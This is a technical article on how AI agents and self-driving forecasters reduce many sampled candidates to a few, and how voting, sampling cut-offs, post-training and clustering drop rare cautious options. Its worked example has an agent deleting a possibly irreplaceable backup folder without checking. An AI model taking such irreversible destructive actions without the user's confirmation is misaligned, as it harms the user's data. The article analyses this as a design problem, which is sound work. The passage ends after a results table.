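# Keeping rare but important options when an agent reduces many samples to a few

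## From many samples to one action

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Most current agents rely on a large language model to propose those actions, and the model can give different proposals for the same request. Developers often have the model generate several outputs for one decision, then reduce them to the one or few that the agent will act on. The planning software in self-driving cars does something similar with predictions, such as the paths another driver might take at a junction. Reducing the samples usually improves results, but it also tends to favour the most frequent ones, so the agent may discard a proposal that appeared only once and would have prevented a serious loss.

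Each sampled output is a *candidate*, and the *candidate pool* is all the candidates for one decision before the system discards any. Each candidate proposes an *option*, and ten candidates may propose the same option in different words. The *selection step* is everything that reduces the pool to what the agent acts on. A *rare important option* makes up a small share of the pool, but discarding it would greatly increase the expected or worst-case loss. Many such options are *cautious*, meaning that the agent inspects something, asks, waits, limits the action or declines it.

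### Generating, grouping and choosing

For any request, a language model defines a probability distribution over outputs: every text it could produce has some probability of appearing. Drawing a sample means producing one text according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. Near zero, the model almost always gives its likeliest continuation, and higher values give unlikely continuations more of a chance. A distribution can have several *modes*, meaning distinct clusters of likely outcomes or behaviours. The other driver at the junction yields or goes first, and few plausible paths lie in between. (Statisticians also use "the mode" for the single most common value.)

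Test scores show the benefit of drawing more than one sample. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on SRE-Bench, a benchmark in which models work out a program's logic without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%.

Figures of this kind count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a working agent has to commit to one attempt, usually without an answer key. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) distinguish *coverage*, whether a right answer appears anywhere among the samples, from *selection*, the task of returning it. More samples raise coverage but may not improve selection, and can even make it worse. In their view, the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, except in the few fields that have a reliable checker, such as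 a proof assistant. Coverage also applies to the reduced set, and this is what matters for an agent, because it can't choose an option that has already been dropped. The *retention rate* is the share of the pool's important options that survive selection.

The simplest way to choose is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, tested it on AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 35.7% right with one sample, and a vote among eight samples raised that to 45.9%. At least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time, so perfect selection would have added about 26 percentage points, of which the vote added about ten. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 69.3%, 78.7% and 83.5%.

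The main alternative is a *selector*, a model that compares or scores candidates and picks one to use. In best-of-n, the selector takes the top candidate out of n.

Long outputs have to be grouped before the system can choose among them. Two programs of 200 lines almost never match word for word, so the system can't count matches until it has decided which programs are equivalent. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) documents the full sequence of generating, grouping and choosing. OpenAI's o1-ioi system entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as human contestants. The model generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote test inputs, and the system ran every program on 256 of them and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. The system then ranked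 the clusters using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. Each time it submitted the best program from the top cluster, it lowered that cluster's score so that it would also draw from other clusters.

OpenAI's system scored 213 points. Fifty random submissions would have averaged 156, so selection added almost 60 points. But when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal line. The contest counts a contestant's best attempt at each subtask, so 362 is roughly the highest score the pool could have produced, and selection achieved about three-fifths of that. Selection clearly beat chance but still discarded a good deal of value, though here it lost correct programs rather than cautious actions.

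Selection can also work without clustering. A later OpenAI model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems when OpenAI took 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) used clustering again, ranked the clusters in a tournament, and reached gold-medal level with models that anyone can download. Generating 5,000 candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and ranking them took about another 7.3 billion.

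Commercial products offer parallel sampling too. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* documents a setting for its coding agent that requests up to four attempts at one task. OpenAI's original announcement, quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited users to look through the responses and "pick the best approach". Anthropic described automatic selection in September 2025. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, without parallel sampling, and 82.0% when the company sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests and had a scoring model pick from the rest. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a looser arrangement, in which the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering.

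In these examples, Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce several finished pieces of work to compare. An agent on somebody's own computer can rarely do that, because there is only one computer and its files change as the agent works. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made the choice before each action instead. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, a second and generally stronger model picked the one it judged most likely to make progress, and only that action ran. With eight candidates, the pass rate of the weaker of the two proposing models rose from 47.5% to 55.2% on 89 command-line tasks. Choosing before acting matters when nobody can undo the action, because the better options are no longer available once it runs.

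### The backup folder

Suppose a user tells an agent to free some disk space, and the agent generates 11 candidates. Ten delete an old backup folder immediately. The other first checks whether another backup exists, and deletes the folder only if it does. Grouping the candidates leaves two options, with ten votes and one, so under a majority vote the agent deletes the folder without checking.

Now suppose there is a 2% chance that this folder is the only backup. Losing the only backup costs 1,000 units and checking costs 5. (The numbers are invented; the units could be euros or minutes of work.) The expected loss of an option is its loss in each possible case, multiplied by the probability of that case, and added up. For deleting at once it is

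0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20.

Checking first has a loss of 5 in either case, assuming the check always gives the right answer and the agent can find space elsewhere without further loss. Checking is therefore the better option, with a quarter of the expected loss of immediate deletion, even though it received only one vote in eleven. Over a thousand such requests, immediate deletion would destroy about 20 irreplaceable backups, for a loss of 20,000 units, compared with 5,000 for checking each time.

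The ranking of the actions depends on p, the chance that the folder is the only backup. Deleting at once has an expected loss of 1,000 × p, and checking first has a loss of 5. These are equal when p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. When p is lower than that, the majority's choice, deleting at once, has the lower expected loss.

| Chance that the folder is the only backup | Expected loss, deleting at once | Expected loss, checking first |
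|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 20 | 5 |
| 5% | 50 | 5 |

Checking first is still better when the check is less reliable. If it detects the danger only 80% of the time, the expected loss is 5 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 9, less than half the expected loss of 20 without checking. The probability of danger at which checking breaks even rises to 0.625%. Someone who cared mainly about the worst case would lean further towards checking, and measures of tail risk can express that preference.

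The checking option's share of the pool, about 9%, measures how often the model proposes to check, which is different from the 2% chance that deletion turns out badly. The two can be related. If the model had already read a log that mentioned a second copy, it would probably propose deletion more often, and the danger would be smaller. But a vote doesn't take the 1,000 or the 5 into account. Each of the ten candidates that propose deletion would turn out well 98 times in 100 and would always avoid the check. The model can therefore be right about the most likely case in every one of those candidates and still lead the agent to the choice with the higher expected loss.

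Developers have some protection against this deletion that does not depend on votes. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for developers using GPT-5.6 recommends an instruction that requires confirmation before destructive actions. It also warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can produce needless requests for approval of safe actions. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. Rules like these work best when someone has recognised the danger in advance, and they help less when an action looks routine and only one candidate in the pool treats it as risky.

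### Rare actions and rare scenarios

So far the rare item has been an action the agent may take. Agents and planners also reduce pools of *scenarios*, which are ways the world may turn out that the agent does not choose. The disk-space request has two scenarios, one where another backup exists and one where this folder is the only backup.

To choose correctly, the agent needs to keep both the 2% scenario and the option to check. Suppose it keeps both actions but plans only for the likelier scenario. Deleting at once then appears to carry no loss, while checking still carries a loss of 5. The agent compares the two correctly and deletes the folder. If it instead keeps both scenarios but drops the option to check, it can calculate that deleting has an expected loss of 20, but it has no better action to choose.

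Losing a rare action and losing a rare scenario also call for different fixes. The agent needs only one copy of an action, because the action's share of the pool doesn't affect its expected loss. When it keeps a scenario, it must also keep the scenario's probability. If it reduced the futures to one example of each kind and then treated them as equally likely, it would calculate an expected loss of 500 for deletion, and the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution, however burdensome.

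Examples of reducing scenarios are harder to find on the developers' pages than examples of reducing actions. A sample prompt in OpenAI's guidance comes close. It has the model review a plan for moving a database, look for failures that could cause data loss or long downtime, estimate the impact and likelihood of each, and return the five most important in order of severity. This is a single request rather than a vote over samples, but it cuts a list of possible futures to a fixed length. Ordering by severity gives an unlikely disaster a fair chance of staying on the list, whereas ordering by likelihood alone would push it towards the bottom.

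### Most rare candidates are mistakes

The single vote in the example could just as easily have gone to a candidate that deletes the folder's parent directory, including much that the user wanted to keep. That candidate would have the same share of the pool as the check. In practice, most rare candidates are mistakes, which is why selection exists.

The evidence for selection is fairly strong. Zhao and colleagues found that when a large majority of the eight samples agreed, the majority answer was typically correct, so the dissenting answers in those cases were mostly errors. The selectors that Bhandari and colleagues tested picked malformed or empty commands less often than a random draw from the same candidates. On 36 harder tasks, a language model judge flagged 42% of the weaker generator's ordinary runs for looping, where the agent repeats itself without making progress. With a selector,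 the share fell to about a quarter.

The same selectors also favoured actions that edited, installed or tested something over actions that only read or inspected a file. The instruction to pick whatever made progress probably explains much of this. Checking for a second backup is also an inspection, so the finding is directly relevant to the disk-space example, but it is far from showing harm. The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns and passed more tasks, and the judge found no statistically significant increase in risky actions or in files overwritten without a check. The measurements cover only kinds of action, so they don't show whether any of the rejected inspections would have prevented a loss.

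Rarity alone is no reason to keep a candidate. A system that acted on every proposal with one vote in eleven would mostly act on errors, and an agent that stopped to check every folder would waste effort wherever the chance of loss was below the break-even point. The reason to keep the check is that it takes 5 units and saves 1,000 in one scenario in fifty.

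## Getting the rare option into the sample

In the disk-space example, one of the 11 candidates proposed checking for another backup. If none had, the agent would have deleted the folder under any selection rule, because a selection step can only keep what the model has generated. Whether a rare option gets into the pool depends on its probability, the number of samples, the sampling settings, and the model's training.

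### How many samples a rare option needs

Suppose a model proposes a certain option with probability p each time it answers. One sample misses the option with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 10% and n = 11 this comes to 69%, so a model that proposes the check one time in ten would leave it out of the pool in nearly a third of such requests. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of including it is log 0.05 / log(1 − p), rounded up, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n.

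| Probability of the option per sample | Chance that 11 samples include it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 29 |
| 5% | 43% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

For small p the last column is close to 3/p, so halving the probability doubles the number of samples needed. A larger pool is also harder to choose from. Among 299 samples, a 1% option appears three times on average, and so does any mistake with the same probability.

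The weak point in this calculation is independence. Two draws from the same model with the same prompt are statistically independent, but p differs between requests and isn't known in advance. Suppose the model proposes the check 20% of the time for half of all requests and never for the other half. The average is still 10%, but 11 samples include the check in only 46% of requests, and no number of samples can raise that above 50%. Anything the candidates have in common can have this effect, such as a log file that all of them misread or the opening steps of a plan. Shared errors also weaken majority votes. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to make outputs more varied, describes how repeated samples go over the same trajectories in practice and rarer but stronger outputs become harder to find.

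### What the sampling settings remove

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Setting the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at one step, at a temperature of 1, the model will begin either a deletion command, with probability 90%, or an inspection, with probability 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the inspection's probability falls to 1.2%, and the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once rises from 29 to 245.

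Most systems also cut off unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 95%. Min-p sampling keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Cutting them makes sense because most of the vocabulary would be nonsense at any given point, and one nonsensical token can derail the rest of a text.

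The effects of temperature and top-p compound. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p threshold of 95% and a top-k of 20. In the example, that temperature reduces the inspection from 10% to 2.5%. The deletion command then has 97.5%, which passes the threshold on its own, so top-p removes the inspection. With p = 0, the formula gives zero for every n, and every sample would delete the folder. In a two-way choice, these settings remove any alternative that started below about 15%.

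Real agents are usually less exposed to this problem because the option has more than one chance to enter the sample. They often reason before they act, an inspection can begin in several ways, and two different commands may share their first token. But the cut-off also applies at each of those points, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such losses build up. For instance, if a cut-off keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of ten steps, only about 35% of the acceptable outputs are still reachable.

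They also explain why a better cut-off is hard to find. At one step in a story, they tried next tokens down to rank 80,000, let the model complete each version with its most likely continuation, and had another model judge the results. Acceptable continuations were scattered among unacceptable ones far down the ranking, so any cut-off either drops good tokens or admits bad ones. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this, because much of the probability it takes from the top-ranked tokens goes to unacceptable ones in the tail.

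To measure how much variety the cut-offs remove, the team built an idealised filter that kept only tokens already judged acceptable, and applied it to just the first two steps. The outputs scored 0.40 on a measure of variety in meaning. Among settings that kept at least 80% of outputs acceptable, the best scores were 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Sampling with no filter also scored 0.25, so switching the filter off does not restore the lost variety. These scores are averages with a wide spread. The study also treats all acceptable outputs as equally valuable, so it shows that cut-offs lose good alternatives, but not how often the lost ones were important.

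### How training narrows the outputs

A language model starts as a *base model*, which learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then apply *post-training*, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and continues with training on human preferences or rewards. Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training for reward doesn't make the model less fluent.

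Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an output y, π(y) for its probability after training, and R(y) for its reward. Training then tries to maximise

(average of R(y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) under π. It measures how far the trained model has moved, and β sets how heavily that counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation adds that condition with a multiplier λ, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

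R(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose the base model deletes the folder 90% of the time and checks 10% of the time, and the rewards are 1.0 for deleting and 0.9 for checking, perhaps because raters found the check a little tiresome. With β = 0.1, the check's share falls to 3.9%. With β = 0.01, it falls to about one in 200,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more extreme case with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. If two outputs start equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward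 output 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward sharpens the distribution, and that the KL penalty only pushes against this. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible model can end up with several modes under either direction of the KL term. Some researchers have blamed the direction used in the penalty because it has a reputation for being mode-seeking, meaning that it favours the most probable outcomes at the expense of the rest. The direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and how the differences in reward compare with the differences in original probability.

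Under the formula, two outputs that earn the same reward keep the relative probability they had in the base model. Training that gives 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one therefore never makes a rare correct method more common relative to the usual correct one. The formula can also favour the cautious option. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.22 for the check would make it as likely as deletion. Whether training suppresses the check depends on how much reward people or programs assign to it.

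People's ratings may have a bias of their own here. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better, and model this as R(y) = R_true(y) + α × log π₀(y), where α is the strength of the preference. Substituting this into the solution above gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among outputs of equal true value, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to the power γ is equivalent to sampling whole outputs at temperature 1/γ, so when α equals β, the probability of the rarer option in a two-way choice falls from 10% to 1.2%.

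The test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in other ways. The more typical one may also be clearer, for example, so part of the effect could be a sensible preference.

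In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how output variety changes across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from every stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The "Think" version learned to imitate reasoning written by only two other models, and that imitation stage alone removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. The "Instruct" version learned from a broader set of sources. It lost 38% at the imitation stage and another 23% in the next, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reward training kept 93%. So in this family most of the loss came before reward training, and the formula above describes only part of the problem.

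The narrowing also came with higher accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Think model answered 93% correctly in a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. But its 16 answers to a problem had hardly more variety than a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct outputs only, to see whether the model had lost errors or acceptable alternatives. On a programming benchmark, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety came from wrong outputs. On an instruction-following benchmark, 83% remained, so the model had mostly lost acceptable answers.

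### How alike the samples are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that language models give similar responses to the same request. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100, and drew 50 responses to each from every model, with detailed results for 25 models. They compared the responses by their embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.0 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

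Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures overstate how similar the responses are. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, and its revised text describes this comparison as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. This accounts for much of the effect but not all of it, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

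They also re-examined the original's main example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers appeared to form two clusters, "river" and "weaver". In 750 new responses from 15 models, the river appeared in 80.5%, and many other images appeared much less often. Like the pool in the disk-space example, this one had one dominant option and some rare ones. Most of the rare images came from responses that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared in a response that gave only one. A model can evidently have alternatives available that it almost never gives as its single answer.

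### Knowing the odds without following them

Even a capable model may not be able to correct for all this by deciding to vary its answers. Gu and colleagues tested this with a security patrol in which the model had to inspect one of four servers. The prompt told it to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who knows the frequencies will target the server the model inspects least. Against an even patrol, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls to each model, the choices of Gemini 3 Flash would have let the attacker succeed 96.6% of the time, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash 99.9%.

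Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and server D in about one in a thousand. If the model had followed its instructions, 11 samples would have given a 95% chance of seeing D. At the actual rate, it would take about 3,000. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the distributions, and changing the temperature or the cut-offs didn't fix the problem. Post-training may have made it worse. When asked for a random digit, the post-trained OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave every digit between 6% and 14%.

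The models did much better when they were given a random number between 0 and 1, which the larger ones could reliably convert into a choice with the right probabilities. A developer can therefore let ordinary software make the random choice, but only among options that somebody has already listed.

A similar gap appears when models choose experiments. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan experiments on seven datasets, such as searches for better proteins or reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, the model saw the earlier results and proposed the next batch. The models invoked exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, yet they picked candidates close to those already tested, where the outcome was least uncertain. They did this more than any of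 the statistical strategies in the comparison that used a predictive model. Explicitly telling them to explore had no measurable effect.

Giving the model a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty closed roughly half the gap. When the researchers also removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that the model could learn from them only through the tool, it explored about as much as a standard statistical method. This suggests that the past results in the prompt were anchoring its proposals. However, more exploration did not reliably improve results, and on two of the datasets the models beat the best statistical method despite their tendency to explore less.

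*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found early commitment in a simpler setting. Over 50 rounds, an agent delegated arithmetic questions to either of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one helper, often the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it.

Neither study counted how often precautions were lost. But an agent ten steps into a task also has a long history in its prompt. If that history anchors its proposals in the same way, all the candidates for the next step will tend to continue what it has been doing. The agent would then propose stopping to check less often than we would expect from the model's general ability.

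### Remedies and their costs

Drawing more samples raises n in the formula, while most other remedies try to raise p. This is the simplest remedy and requires no knowledge of what is missing, but each sample takes a full generation. Extra samples increase errors and useful options in the same proportion, and they can't recover options that the sampling settings exclude. A higher temperature raises p for rare options without extra computation, but it also makes nonsense more likely.

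Rewording the prompt takes almost no extra effort. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings on 12 topics, such as asking for an unexpected metaphor or giving the model the role of a poet, and all five increased the variety of the embeddings. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the responses that could be classified to about 35%. New ideas matter more to an agent than new phrasing, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

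Using several models multiplies the work of setting up and running the system, and the overlap that Jiang and colleagues found suggests that a second model will often repeat the first one's most common answer. The choice of model still matters, since the metaphors in the tail came largely from five of the 15. A base model or one with lighter post-training would add more variety, but also more mistakes.

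An agent can also request several options in one response. The model generates each item with the earlier ones in context and tends not to repeat them, so the independence formula no longer applies and a short list can contain more distinct options than the same number of separate samples. Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model for several responses with a probability for each. One version requests only responses with a probability below 10%. At five responses per call, 30 candidates take six calls instead of 30. On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, it found more of those answers, and nearly all its responses were still correct. Quality fell somewhat on the creative tasks, though less with larger models, and very long lists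 also reduced it.

Asking for a list may increase variety more than asking for probabilities does. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01, although for poems the probabilities accounted for more of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, the same request with probabilities 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt 77.6%. With a small Llama model, adding probabilities to the plain request helped slightly. Like shares of the pool, the stated probabilities don't measure the risk of an action.

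Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they mainly tested suppressing the model's written reasoning, which restored no variety on most tasks. In an experiment with another open model, Zhang and colleagues found that direct requests for poems kept 24% of the base model's variety after preference training, whereas Verbalized Sampling kept 67%. Prompting can therefore recover much of the lost variety, at least for poems. Developers who train their own models can also change the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give rarer outputs extra reward once they pass a quality threshold, so that the best possible policy makes all the good outputs equally likely. That would help the check only if it already scored above that threshold. Planners that can estimate consequences can also sample in proportion to risk.

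These experiments used metaphors, digits, state names and proteins, so their relevance to cautious options in agent work is an inference. Still, the formula suggests a measure that takes only one extra generation. For the disk-space request, a developer could have the system generate ten candidates as usual and an eleventh from a prompt that asks for a way to inspect before deleting. This raises p for that option from 10% to nearly 100%, but it only covers precautions the developer has thought of. Asking for several different approaches, including ones that delete nothing, is less certain to produce the inspection step but may produce precautions the developer has not thought of.

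## Grouping similar candidates

Once a rare option is in the pool, grouping is the next step that can lose it. Grouping can split one option into many small groups, none of which looks strong enough to keep, or merge two options so that one is lost. Both failures are easiest to see in software that predicts traffic for self-driving cars, where the candidates are paths on a map and the distance between them is measured in metres.

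### From 64 paths to five

A motion forecaster uses a map and the recent movements of nearby road users to predict where each will go over the next few seconds. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical one from the self-driving company Waymo. The model produces 64 possible paths for a vehicle, each with a probability, and then reduces them to six. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) drew up to 512 samples from each of eight copies of a later Waymo model, and also reduced them to six.

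These paths are scenarios, not actions. The self-driving car's planner needs a short list because it has to react in real time, and each extra path adds to the combinations it must consider. A long list can also make driving less safe. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that a planner with many improbable paths to avoid may brake abruptly in ordinary traffic.

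Wu and colleagues compare three ways to reduce 64 paths to five. *Greedy selection* keeps the five most probable paths and never compares paths with each other.

*Non-maximum suppression* removes near-duplicate paths. It keeps the most probable path, discards every other path too close to it, and repeats this with the remaining paths until it has kept five. In most of their tests, Wu and colleagues treated two paths as duplicates if their end points were within 1.2 metres of each other.

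*Weighted k-means* merges paths instead of discarding them. It starts with five provisional centres and assigns each of the 64 paths to the centre with the nearest end point. It then replaces each centre with the weighted mean of the paths in its group,

centre = Σ pₖyₖ / Σ pₖ,

where yₖ is the position along path k at a given moment, pₖ is the probability of that path, and both sums run over the group. If a group contains a path that ends 10 metres ahead with a probability of 4% and another that ends 13 metres ahead with a probability of 2%, the new centre ends 11 metres ahead. The method repeats the assignment and the averaging until the centres stop moving, and the five centres are the result.

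Working systems often combine these steps. Wayformer first picks a small set of centres so that every path ends within a fixed distance of one, each time choosing the path that covers the most remaining probability. It then refines the centres by weighted averaging. *Kraken* (Antonenko, Konev and colleagues, 2023), a forecaster from Yandex, searches for near-duplicates and either keeps the most probable one or averages them. The resulting path receives the combined probability of its group, which matters for any planner that later uses the probabilities.

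### Splitting one option into many

Suppose a car approaches a junction, and the forecaster gives a 70% chance that it will go straight and a 30% chance that it will turn right. The forecast divides "straight" into 14 paths with 5% each, which differ slightly in speed, and "right turn" into 15 paths with 2% each. Greedy selection takes the five most probable paths, which all go straight and together hold only 25% of the probability. The planner therefore receives no right turn, despite the 30% chance of one.

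Which option is lost here depends on how finely the forecaster split each one, and only partly on how likely each one was. If the forecaster had split the right turn into five paths with 6% each, greedy selection would have kept those five and dropped the 70% majority.

Non-maximum suppression helps if the distance within which it treats paths as duplicates is large enough. Suppose the 14 straight paths assume different speeds, so their end points are 2 metres apart. With a limit of 1.2 metres, none of them counts as a duplicate, and the five survivors again all go straight. At most three straight paths can survive if the limit is 10 metres, which leaves room for a right turn. Weighted k-means will usually give the right turn at least one centre, because its end points lie far from the others. Adding up the probabilities in each group then recovers the original 70% and 30%.

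Wu and colleagues trace this splitting to the way developers train many forecasters. For each recorded drive, training adjusts only the predicted path closest to what the driver did. This "winner-take-all" rule keeps all 64 paths from converging on one average. But Wu and colleagues show that it amounts to k-means clustering of the training data, which splits natural clusters when there are too many centres. A common behaviour such as a right turn is then divided among many paths, each with a small share of its probability. In a two-dimensional demonstration with three true clusters and five learned ones, the three most probable learned clusters missed one of the true clusters.

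An agent that counts exact matches can split options in the same way. Suppose that five of 11 candidates contain an identical deletion command and the other six each propose a different check, such as listing the other drives, searching the cloud account, or reading the backup log. Exact matching produces one group of five and six groups of one, so the agent deletes the folder even though most candidates proposed a check first. This could be common, since there are usually more ways to investigate something than to delete it, but that is a guess.

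### Merging two options into one

Now suppose a forecaster predicts ten equally likely paths around an obstacle in the road. Nine pass it 2 metres to the left and one passes 2 metres to the right. If k-means puts all ten in one group, the centre lies

(9 × 2 − 1 × 2) / 10 = 1.6 metres to the left.

Averaging removes the right-hand path and leaves what looks like an ordinary left-hand path that runs a little close to the obstacle. A planner that relies on this average may treat the right-hand gap as free, even though there is a 10% chance that the other car will be there. The average can also be a path that nobody would drive. If five paths passed on each side, it would run straight through the obstacle.

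Whether the ten paths are grouped together depends on how the system measures distance. Wu and colleagues' version of k-means compares only end points. If all ten paths return to the middle of the lane after the obstacle, their end points coincide, and the method can't separate left from right however many centres it has. Non-maximum suppression on end points has the same weakness, because it would keep either one of the left-hand paths or the right-hand one and discard the rest as duplicates. Comparing positions as the car passes the obstacle would show a gap of 4 metres between the left-hand and right-hand paths.

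Antonenko and colleagues tried comparing predictions by their final points alone and by their positions after 3, 5 and 8 seconds, then picked whichever rule gave the best benchmark score for each type of road user. The score is higher when accurate predictions are near the top of the list and lower when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppressing near-duplicates raised it from 0.329 to 0.365 and left the average distance error almost unchanged. This is a good reason to remove duplicates, but the tuning defines a duplicate by the benchmark's tolerances, which may not match the differences that would change what a planner should do.

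Kraken also has a rule that more directly removes a rare and serious scenario. To predict two vehicles together, it combines six paths for one with six for the other, and discards every combination in which they collide. Most such combinations are artefacts of predicting the vehicles separately. But Antonenko and colleagues warn that collisions do happen, and that discarding all predicted collisions could make the self-driving car less safe.

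### Results on recorded traffic

Wu and colleagues tested the three methods with three forecasters on two collections of recorded traffic, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They reduced 64 paths to five and scored the five in two ways. The final-position error is the distance between the vehicle's true end point and the nearest of the five predicted ones. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the five comes close enough to the truth. For Wayformer, they also report results for a version trained to produce only five paths from the start.

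| Method (Wayformer) | nuScenes, final error | nuScenes, miss rate | Waymo, final error | Waymo, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 8.29 m | 0.712 | 10.99 m | 0.695 |
| Non-maximum suppression | 7.02 m | 0.637 | 10.78 m | 0.684 |
| Merging by weighted k-means | 3.05 m | 0.627 | 4.97 m | 0.757 |
| Trained to produce five | 2.98 m | 0.584 | 3.71 m | 0.624 |

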